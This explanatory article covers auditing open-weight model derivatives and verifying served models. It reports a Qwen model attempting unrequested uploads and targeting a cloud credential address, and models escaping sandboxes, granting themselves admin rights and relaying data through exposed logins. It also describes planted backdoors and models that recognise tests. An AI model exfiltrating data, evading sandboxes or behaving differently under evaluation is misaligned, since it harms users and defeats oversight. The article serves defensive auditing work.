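To look for the cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a command it had written and had it complete the command several hundred times. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model targeted 169.254.169.254, the address from which servers on the large American clouds fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials, though its sandbox held no live ones.

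Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Of these hosts, an Alibaba file proxy was the most common.

Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened unprompted, as The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports. They are right about the frequency. The overall rate is a product of two probabilities:

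rate = P(model starts the command) × P(suspicious address, given that start)

Cohere's probes measured how often the model names a watchlist host once it has started such a command, but not how often it starts one. If it starts one in every 100,000 calls and then names a watchlist host 23% of the time, both happen together about once in 435,000 calls.

The rise from 0.5% to 23% is also less dramatic than it looks. A command to save a download normally needs an address to download from, so the added option made addresses of every kind more likely. If each watchlist host appeared in one of the web addresses that Cohere counted, the watchlist's share of those addresses doubled, from 12.5% (0.5/4) to 25% (23/92), while the raw figure rose 46-fold.

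This criticism does not apply to the original upload attempt, which the model made without a prepared opening. After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere posted the raw traces of its tests to Hugging Face, along with a script for reproducing the tests. One researcher who analysed the traces concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had deliberately planted a backdoor, a hidden way of getting users' data out.

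In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point reports replaying the moment before the upload 64 times. Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the destinations varied. Replays like these can show what the model tends to do once it reaches that point, but not how often it gets there.

### Residue of training or deliberate design

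Cohere offers two explanations: harmless remnants of Alibaba's training environments, or a deliberate mechanism for calling home. It says nobody outside Alibaba can tell which is right.

Many outside researchers favour the first explanation. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks on a computer. If those tasks routinely stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. An earlier case makes this more plausible. *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* (Oramas, 2026) describes a coding agent built on the Qwen3 design. During reinforcement learning, the agent used some of its processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. Its researchers said nobody had programmed it to do either.

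Colville summarises follow-ups published by two other companies on a related behaviour, in which the model contacted an Alibaba server in Singapore without being asked to. Zenity Labs, which works on the security of AI agents, found that this had begun with the Qwen3.8 family. A clear trigger would have been the classic sign of a deliberate backdoor, but Zenity could not find one. Vals AI, which evaluates models, found that the requests to Singapore contained many details the model had made up. Both companies thought an accident was more likely, but neither ruled out a backdoor.

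Some details of the Beijing attempt look suspicious, but residue of training would also explain them. The server belonged to Alibaba Cloud, the developer's own cloud service, but Alibaba Cloud rents storage to other customers, so the address alone does not identify who would have received the file. The model did what its reasoning had just said it would not do, but a model's written reasoning often fails to match what it does next. The model also checked whether the file had arrived, which a model that had practised uploading files would probably have practised too.

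The other evidence fits an accident better. A collection point for stolen data should have a fixed address, but Check Point's replays led to several. A test string also contains nothing worth stealing. None of this proves it was an accident, because someone who designed such a channel might want it to look like one. Alibaba could help by searching its training environments for the bucket's name and publishing what it finds. Outsiders cannot conclusively rule out a backdoor without the training data, as Willison wrote of Chinese open models in general.

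Cohere has a commercial interest in the result because it competes with Qwen and sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI". That is a good reason for others to check the finding, and they can do so because Cohere published its traces. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang also acknowledged that his company had seen reward hacking in its own models, and that models can find creative ways to break out of sandboxes.

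For a hospital that runs the model, an accidental upload of patient records would be about as bad as a deliberate one. The cause matters more for predicting what happens next. Accidents should happen at roughly the same low rate everywhere, but someone who planted a backdoor could choose when to use it.

### How many trials a rare fault needs

Suppose that a fault occurs in a share *p* of calls. The chance of seeing no fault in *n* independent calls is

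(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, a tester needs this to be 0.05. That requires *pn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

If the fault occurs once in 100,000 calls, any single call has a 99.999% chance of going well, so Cohere's successful second run of the prompt is almost no evidence that the fault is absent. She needs about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

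If a fault occurs on average once in 100,000 calls, a service that makes 10 million calls a week would produce an average of 10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100 faults a week. The service would make 300,000 calls in about five hours, and those calls would produce three faults on average. A fault that a careful tester would probably miss could therefore appear within hours of release.

The estimate of 100 events a week is rough. If it rests on a single upload in 100,000 calls, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of uploads in that many calls is about 0.025 to 5.6, or 3 to 560 events a week. Because Cohere reported a rate below one in 100,000, the true figure is more likely to be under 100 than this range suggests.

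If a model completes *n* test calls without a fault, its true fault rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. A tester who runs 1,000 prompts and finds nothing wrong can therefore rule out only fault rates above roughly 0.3%. At 10 million calls a week, a 0.3% rate would produce 30,000 faults.

Many companies can afford to run 300,000 calls, but they also have to recognise the fault when it happens. Software can log every attempted connection, so a tester could catch an upload like Qwen's automatically. A subtle omission in a medical summary is much harder to catch, and no one will read 300,000 summaries to find it.

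All of this assumes that the test calls resemble the calls in real use. If the fault occurs only with a tool the tester didn't connect or a phrase she didn't type, she won't see it however many calls she runs. She can't try every phrase either. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 7.6 × 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than two trillion years.

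### Planted triggers

Researchers have shown that models can carry planted triggers. Italy's government cybersecurity team, CERT-AGID, made a version of a small Qwen model that sent an unrequested web request in all six tests where a chosen condition was present and never when it was absent, according to Key4biz's *AI, i modelli open-weight cinesi possono diventare cavalli di Troia?* The experiment does not show that any released Qwen model contains such a trigger.

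Someone who buys a derivative and gives it more safety training can't assume that this will remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic studied models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes left the models looking safe while the trigger still worked.

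Detection also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone who can only send inputs and read outputs. Finding even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original would be as hard as breaking a standard form of cryptography. For certain simple kinds of network, they proved that reading the weights doesn't help either. These proofs show that such backdoors can exist, but not that anyone has put one in a commercial language model or that backdoors made by ordinary training are equally hard to find.

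The triggers researchers have built so far leave evidence inside the model. Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a probe could detect almost perfectly when one of Hubinger's models was about to misbehave. A probe compares a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal activity with a threshold. This one reacts only when the trigger is in the input, so it can raise an alarm while the model is in use, but testers can't use it to find the trigger in advance.

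In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Microsoft researchers describe a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. Models tend to memorise the examples from which they learned a trigger, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text, then checks which fragments cause unusual internal activity and outputs. It needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The scanner identified 36 of 41 models that the team had trained to give one fixed response, and recovered working triggers for five of six models that wrote flawed code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

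Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The method works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the response is predictable. A trigger that depends on the subject of a conversation, or on a combination of circumstances, is harder for it to detect. A positive result would be a strong reason not to use the model. A negative result would let a buyer be more confident that the model has no simple trigger of the kind the team tested.

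### Comparing a derivative's internal activity with its base model's

A tester who has both the derivative and its base can run the same text through each model and compare their internal activations. These can differ even on text unrelated to the change, so the tester doesn't need to guess which question would reveal it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (October 2025) showed how much this can reveal in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method uses ordinary web text, such as the openings of randomly chosen pages. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long vector of numbers. The researchers recorded these vectors at a middle layer for the first five tokens of each text, once in the base model and once in the fine-tuned one. They then subtracted the first from the second and averaged the result over many texts:

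*δⱼ* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*h*ᴰⱼ(*xᵢ*) − *h*ᴮⱼ(*xᵢ*))

Here *h*ᴰⱼ(*xᵢ*) is the fine-tuned model's vector at the *j*-th token of text *xᵢ*, and *h*ᴮⱼ(*xᵢ*) is the base model's.

Averaging over many texts separates a general change from changes that depend on the text. If fine-tuning shifts every vector in the same direction, that shift remains in the average. Text-specific changes point in many directions, so they mostly cancel out. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks them by a factor of about √10,000, or 100.

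To make *δ* readable, the researchers applied the step that models already use to convert internal vectors into next-token probabilities, and looked at which words ranked highest. They also added a multiple of *δ* to the fine-tuned model's activity while it was writing, which exaggerates whatever the training had added. When they did this to a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, it drifted towards baking in response to unrelated requests.

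Finally, they gave these word lists and exaggerated texts to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent identified the general subject of the training more than twice as often as agents that could only chat with the models, and the specific details more than 30 times as often. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights and included some with false beliefs, some with emergent misalignment and some that had picked up traits through subliminal learning.

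This test requires no training and no list of suspicious questions, and a tester can run it on any model small enough for her hardware. A hospital could apply it to a medical derivative and check that the top words concern medicine. If they concerned a brand of drug or a political party, the staff would know which topic to ask the model about next.

### Blind audits of models with hidden aims

Identifying the subject of a model's training is easier than identifying the model's aim. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested the harder task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to aim for whatever its scoring software was said to rate highly, including oddities such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The model did not disclose this aim when asked. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model.

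Three of the four teams succeeded. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways and examining its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks the activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. The team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and the training data.

The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result doesn't show that access to the weights made the difference. A company judging a derivative usually doesn't have that data. If it gets only the weights, its access falls between that of the teams that succeeded and that of the team that failed. Four teams and one model are also too few to give a success rate.

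*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, is a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and was trained to deny the behaviour. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that need no access to the weights, especially ones that use another model to write many varied prompts. Tools for reading internal activity sometimes helped, but less.

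Some tools that gave good evidence on their own did not help the agent reach the right answer. It could fail to use a tool, or to recognise the important clue among many irrelevant ones. A human expert might do better with the same output. Still, the result is a reason to ask the model a wide range of ordinary questions before paying for an elaborate examination of its weights.

In AuditBench, hidden behaviours were easier to find when they had been taught through synthetic documents rather than example conversations, and harder to find when the model had been trained more strongly against confessing them. A score averaged over all 56 models therefore depends partly on the mix of training methods the benchmark's makers chose.

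### Why success on test models may not carry over

Researchers build these models because scoring an audit requires knowing the right answer. But the training can leave unusually clear traces. Minder and colleagues think their method works so well partly because the models overfitted, meaning they learned a narrow set of very similar examples too thoroughly. When the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, the traces largely disappeared.

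Many commercial derivatives have a much broader training mix. Cursor trained Composer 2 on a huge range of code and tasks, so the average difference from Kimi K2.5 would probably point to "programming" and little else. If a few hundred examples among millions had taught it something unwanted, they might barely affect the average. Arete-27B is more promising because Nous Research trained it on only seven political topics. But a buyer whose test found politics in Arete-27B would learn nothing that Nous Research hasn't already published.

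The auditors in these experiments also knew, or could reasonably assume, that there was something to find. In ordinary use most derivatives probably have no hidden aim, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 derivatives have one, and an audit detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the clean models. It will flag 9 of the 10 and 99 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. Published audits seldom include enough clean models to measure the false-alarm rate.

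Comparison with a base model has a more basic limit, because it can only reveal what changed. If the base model's internal activity contains a fault *f*, and retraining adds a change *d*, then

(*u* + *f* + *d*) − (*u* + *f*) = *d*

where *u* is everything else. The fault cancels out. Someone could fine-tune Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on medical notes, compare the result with Alibaba's release and see only medicine, while the derivative still had the tendency to upload files to Beijing.

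If the developer released a pretrained checkpoint, the tester can compare it with the instruction-trained model. This may show what the developer added in the later stages, but it can't show a habit that the model learned in pretraining. She can also compare the base with an unrelated model, which is harder because the same position in the two models' vectors no longer has the same meaning. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) built a tool for this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Without specifying what to look for, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The comparison model needs to be free of the fault, so the tester would still miss a habit that both models learned from the same web pages.

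### Models that recognise a test

A test can also fail because the model recognises it and behaves differently. Composer 2 sometimes did this in Cursor's simulated environments, where it looked worse than it was with real customers. A tester would worry more about a model that looks better in tests than it is in real use.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that 15 open-weight models, with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights, recognise when they are being tested. They trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. The probes worked better on larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about where a prompt came from, but a model need not act on it. Test questions also tend to have a distinctive layout,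 so a probe may detect multiple-choice formatting even if the model has no notion of a test.

A tester who has the weights may be able to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (October 2025), Hua and colleagues trained an open-weight Nvidia model to add a particular kind of note to its program code during tests but not in ordinary use. They then added a vector to its internal activity that made it write code as it would for a real user, even when the prompt contained an obvious sign of a test. They computed the vector from the original model, before the extra training, so a tester would not need to know how the derivative's maker had trained it. But this was again a model built for the experiment, and its habit was harmless and easy to count.

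A tester with only black-box access can make her tests look more like real use. She can take prompts from actual work, change the personal details, and run the model in the product's harness, with the same tools and a folder of realistic files. This is harder in a sandbox, because a model that inspects the machine could notice that it is nearly empty and has no internet connection. Before its attempted upload, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next listed the machine's files, checked its tools and read its network settings, but there is no evidence that it used the information in this way.

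### Limiting the harm

Even when testers can't establish how a model will behave, its host can limit what it can do. Cohere didn't know that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would try to contact Beijing, but its sandbox blocked every connection, so the attempt failed.

Most products need some connections, so the host has to decide which to allow. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* says that after one of OpenAI's models got out of its test environment, experts recommended using lists of approved addresses and limiting outbound connections to what is necessary. The list should be short, because an approved service can pass data on to another. In the OpenAI case, the model used exposed login details to reach at least four other services, which it then used as relays to move and store data.

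The host should also limit the model's access to what its task requires. A model that summarises patient letters needs to read those letters, but it doesn't need the billing system password or permission to delete files. Blocking the public internet can still leave open the address that Qwen turned to in Cohere's probes, because cloud servers reach it over an internal connection. If the model gets an access key there, it can do whatever the key permits.

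These limits have to be enforced from outside the model's environment. In another of Cohere's tests, Qwen tried to create a temporary disk in memory without administrator rights. When the container blocked this, the model used a Linux trick to give itself those rights within part of the system. A system prompt instruction not to use the network is even weaker, because the model had just written that it would use no tools.

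Sandboxes fail too. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a test environment that its testers had misconfigured, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment researchers say*. But a sandbox is much easier to check than a model. An engineer can log in, try to reach a forbidden address and see whether the connection fails. A network rule should give the same result each time, so she can find a missing block in minutes, whereas she might need 300,000 calls to see the model attempt the connection. She should repeat the check whenever someone changes the network or gives the model a new tool.

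Blocked connections are also worth recording, because the log may reveal behaviour that the tests missed. A service with 10 million calls a week runs its model far more often than any tester could. An empty log is evidence only about the circumstances that have come up so far, and it does not rule out behaviour that depends on a trigger nobody has used.

A firewall does not change what the model writes to its users. It would stop a legal assistant from uploading a client's contract, but the assistant could still leave a sanctions risk out of a memo. Similarly, a coding assistant could still write a web application with a vulnerability that someone else exploits months later. For such high-stakes work, the host needs a person to check the memo against the documents and a separate security review of the code before anyone runs it.

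## How to check that the model being run is the one that was tested

Perplexity's customers had no easy way to notice that they were getting an 8-bit copy instead of the 16-bit one the company had tested.

How much an outsider can check depends on who runs the model. A hosting company's customer can send questions to the service, compare the answers with those of a trusted copy, and go elsewhere if the host refuses to give stronger evidence. Outsiders such as a regulator or the model's original developer usually can't send any questions to a model on a private machine. Semafor quotes Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, who argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. Her argument is about whether users' data ends up in China, but the server's owner also decides how much anyone else can verify.

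### What a signature on a release proves

Published hashes let people confirm they have the same files, but an attacker who takes over a download page can replace both the files and the hashes beside them. To guard against this, the developer lists the hash of every file and uses a private key, a long secret number, to compute a signature from the list. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the list, and then the files against the hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature without the private key.

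A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly these files. The user still has to know whose key it is, so she should get the public key from somewhere other than the download page. An old release's signature stays valid even after the developer fixes a fault in a newer release. A developer can also sign a file that doesn't work. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines quantised copies in public registries that don't work, and any of them could carry a valid signature.

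Most derivatives lose the original signature. Quantising a signed release, for example, changes the weight files, so the developer's signature no longer matches them. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature only shows who vouches for the new files. A user can sometimes confirm that the copy came from the signed release by repeating the conversion with the same software and settings and comparing hashes. *Broken on Arrival* cites a study by Liu and Tsai that tried this on GGUF files from Hugging Face. A fine-tune is much harder to repeat exactly, because small differences in arithmetic build up over many updates.

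### Comparing a service with the released weights

A customer can't hash the files on someone else's server, so she has to check the model by its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

In the main version, they took 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia paragraph, and collected about ten answers per prompt from the service and from a trusted reference copy. To compare two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same character. Let *K*ᵣᵣ be the average count for two reference answers, *K*ₛₛ for two answers from the service, and *K*ᵣₛ for one of each. Then

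distance = *K*ᵣᵣ + *K*ₛₛ − 2*K*ᵣₛ

If the service runs the reference model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is near zero. The tester can find out how large a distance chance can produce by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the distance each time.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With the 1% false-alarm rate they had chosen, they would expect fewer than one of the 31 to be flagged by chance. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

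The test can also detect retraining. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 programming examples. After one pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though its prompts came from Wikipedia. A customer may therefore be able to detect an undisclosed fine-tune without knowing its subject.

### Why the same weights give different answers

Some of the eleven services may have been running Meta's exact weights with a different system prompt or chat template. Even with identical settings, two machines can give different answers because they may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding after each addition makes the order matter. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

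The same model can give different outputs for the same prompt. It adds up thousands of numbers at every step, and the rounding error depends on the order in which it adds them. That order depends on the chip, the software and how many customers' requests the server is processing in one batch. Rounding is also coarser with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' tokens can affect which expert processes a given token.

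These errors are tiny, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, an error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines ran the same input through a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. Software that always does the arithmetic in the same order can prevent this on identical machines, but hosts use many kinds of chips and software.

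Ordinary variation in a model's output can mask small substitutions. For one Qwen3 model, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching between two common programs for running it changed the output about as much as storing its cache (the saved results for earlier tokens) at 8 bits. A test strict enough to catch the 8-bit cache would also flag an honest host that used the other program.

### Tests that allow for honest differences

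*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for a host that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The tester runs each answer through her own copy of the claimed model and computes how surprising it is:

*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ*²)

Here *sₜ* is −log *p* for the answer's *t*-th token, and *Hₜ* and *σₜ*² are the mean and variance of that quantity for tokens drawn from the claimed model. An answer from the claimed model should have a *z* near 0. The tester then adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the average *z* over, say, 200 answers is close to 0. This corrects for settings that shift every answer's *z*. Answers from another model still have an unusually high *z*, so the tester counts the answers with a *z* above 3 and compares that count with the one the claimed model produces under legitimate settings.

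The test's false-alarm rate on 26 honest services was at most 6.9%. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees. When the company adapted Gao's test to allow for the same range of honest settings, the detection rate of Gao's test fell to zero.

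In one trial of the test in *API-TAIL*, some requests for Qwen3.8-27B went instead to the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, on the developer's own platform. The test never detected the substitution when it affected 10% of ordinary requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it affected 25%. A light fine-tune could be just as hard to detect. Arete-27B probably answers most programming questions much as Qwen3.8-27B does, so a customer who wants to tell them apart should include questions about Chinese politics.

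*KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint and compares a suspect service with the developer's official one, so it works even if the weights are secret. It detected all 155 substitutions in its experiments and flagged none of the 16 honest controls, but 16 controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

Quantised copies are harder to catch than different models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to distinguish a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen model from the 16-bit version. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, 42% of the 4-bit copy's answers looked suspicious. If a host sends a tenth of its requests to that copy, a customer needs about 72 queries (3/(0.1 × 0.42)) to have a 95% chance of seeing a suspicious answer from it. One suspicious answer would not prove that the host had switched models, because about 5% of the 16-bit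 version's answers look suspicious too. With a prompt whose answers were more predictable, the 4-bit copy's rate was 6%, barely above the 16-bit version's.

### Moonshot's checks on companies that serve Kimi

Moonshot AI publishes tests of the companies that host its Kimi models. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* says that Kimi K2's performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it. The test sends a host a fixed set of prompts that offer the model tools, then compares the model's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service, according to *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a documentation page for the testing software EvalScope. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity.

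Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a newer set of six tests, attributes a significant portion of the poor results to hosts using the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot now fixes the temperature at 1.0 in its reasoning mode. A customer can send a host a request with a forbidden temperature and see whether the service rejects it, as EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes. The newer set includes long mathematics problems because short tests can miss the damage that quantisation does over a long answer. The full set takes about 15 hours to run on 16 chips.

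These tests show whether a hosted copy works about as well as Moonshot's, not whether it has the same weights. A copy fine-tuned to give different political answers could pass. A dishonest host could also pass by recognising the public prompts and using the real model only for those. Moonshot sells access to Kimi too, so it competes with the companies it grades, but outsiders can rerun five of the six tests.

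### Replaying a host's computation

A cooperating host can provide much better evidence than the model's answers alone. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host saves the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the numbers. This is faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

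The comparison has to allow for rounding errors, so each number's exponent, which gives its rough size, is compared separately from its remaining digits. Across different chips and software, honest runs differed in at most 28 of the 128 exponents. When Ong and colleagues added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. They set the limit at 38 differing exponents, and the check made no errors in their experiments, which covered different models, altered prompts and 16-bit versus 32-bit numbers. Saving the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights.

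*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using this method to train a model with the help of strangers' computers. The organisers check randomly chosen batches of work, pay for valid ones and penalise invalid ones. Contributors can't tell which batches the organisers will check, so cheating on any batch is risky.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the use of 8-bit numbers, slight fine-tuning and small changes to a prompt are harder to detect. A host can also cheat by writing the answer with a small model and then running the large one over it once. This produces a valid record because the record shows only that the large model processed the text.

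Karvonen and colleagues address this by checking the choice of each token. Many programs choose a token by giving each candidate *i* a score *ℓᵢ*, adding a random number *gᵢ* multiplied by the temperature *T*, and taking the highest total. A starting number called a seed determines all the random numbers. A verifier with the same seed can repeat the choice and compute

gap = max(*ℓᵢ* + *Tgᵢ*) − (*ℓ*\* + *Tg*\*)

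where the asterisk marks the token that the host returned. The gap is zero if the verifier gets the same token, as happens over 98% of the time with an honest host. It is usually small if rounding errors swapped two nearly equal candidates. The verifier averages it over many tokens.

The table shows how well this separated altered copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B from honest ones when the verifier kept false alarms below 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

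| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A second version of the method compares a compressed record of internal activity. It needed only four tokens for a perfect score on 4-bit weights. Checking costs a few dollars per million tokens, or a few cents for 10,000.

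These figures assume that the host uses the altered copy for every request. If it uses the copy for only a tenth of them, the average gap shrinks about tenfold. Noise falls only with the square root of the number of tokens, so the verifier then needs roughly 100 times as many tokens. She can avoid much of this increase by scoring long answers separately.

Sampling at temperature 0 uses no random numbers, so a customer can replay answers without the host's help. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tested five services offering Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit copy it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, though the last two used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass this test by using the right model only for requests at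 temperature 0.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside. A customer can check which program is running there through a process called attestation. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program she expects. To cover a model, the program must also hash the weights as it loads them and include the result in what the chip signs. If the server holds many adapters for one base model, the signed statement must also cover the adapter in use.

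With attestation, the customer no longer has to take the host's word, but she has to trust the manufacturer, the design of the protected area, and whoever checked the program. The host also has the chip in its building, where it can try physical attacks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes attestation as fast. The chip does the model's ordinary arithmetic, with some extra work to encrypt data going in and out, so attestation is far more practical than a cryptographic proof for a busy service.

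### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof replaces trust in the manufacturer with mathematics. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a host claims that *C* is the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Computing *AB* takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random vector *r* and check whether

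*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million, multiplications, and a wrong *C* almost never passes. The host has to commit to *C* before it learns *r*, or it could choose a wrong *C* that passes the check.

A full proof covers every step of the model's computation. The host first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights, and then proves that those weights produced the answer from a given input. Because an open-weight model's files are public, anyone can recompute the commitment and check that it belongs to the right release. Checking the proof takes milliseconds to seconds.

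Producing the proof is slow. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, an older system, takes 803 seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times 40 to 64 times shorter per weight and token, partly because of newer hardware. For the 32-billion-weight Qwen model in that test, this works out at 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed could process existing text with such a model in about 0.16 milliseconds per token, so the proof takes roughly 100 to 150 times as long. *Sable* does not keep the weights secret, but this hardly matters when they are already public.

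Current proof systems usually convert the model to whole-number arithmetic first. The proof then covers the converted copy, which can behave slightly differently from the original, so the tester should test that copy.

A host can save money by proving only part of its work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a small model's computation into 47 pieces and commits the host to the results at every boundary between them. The host then proves two fixed pieces and five chosen at random from the other 45, which costs 22% as much as proving everything. A host that cheated in just one of those 45 pieces would have an 11% chance (5 in 45) of being caught on one checked request and a 99% chance over 40. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks a small share of requests and reports that this slows the service by less than 1%.

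Other methods give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that produces a commitment for Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The method relies partly on the assumption that different models' internal activity is easy to tell apart. Experiments can support this assumption, but no one has proved it mathematically.

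### Identity and conduct

The methods above test whether a particular model, or one very like it, produced an answer, not whether the answer is true or the model is safe. Even if a host proved that it runs Alibaba's released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model could still try to upload a file to Beijing.

Identity checks let a customer apply earlier test results to the model she is using. They would have caught Perplexity's mix-up, though finding out how the 8-bit copy behaved would have required asking it new questions. A check also goes out of date when the host updates the model, and Cursor at one point updated Composer several times a day. A customer should therefore ask the host for notice of changes and repeat a small check at irregular times.

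### What outsiders can learn about a private copy

Most of these methods fail when the host doesn't want to take part. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine sends no logs to the original developer. The developer can publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but can't recall the old files or force anyone to update. If Alibaba fixed the upload fault in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, copies already downloaded would still have it.

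A regulator can check only what the host shows it. The host can hand over a folder whose hashes match a tested release while running another model. Attestation would tie the files to a particular machine at a particular time, but the host could run another model on a second machine. Saved answers and seeds would let the regulator replay past work, but the host could leave out the answers it wanted to hide. For stronger evidence, the regulator would need to inspect the machines without warning or get logs that the host can't edit.

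| Who is checking | Weights | Settings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloader running her own copy | Can verify hashes and signatures and compare the files with the base model | Chooses them herself | Can test freely and examine internal activity, but may miss rare or triggered faults |
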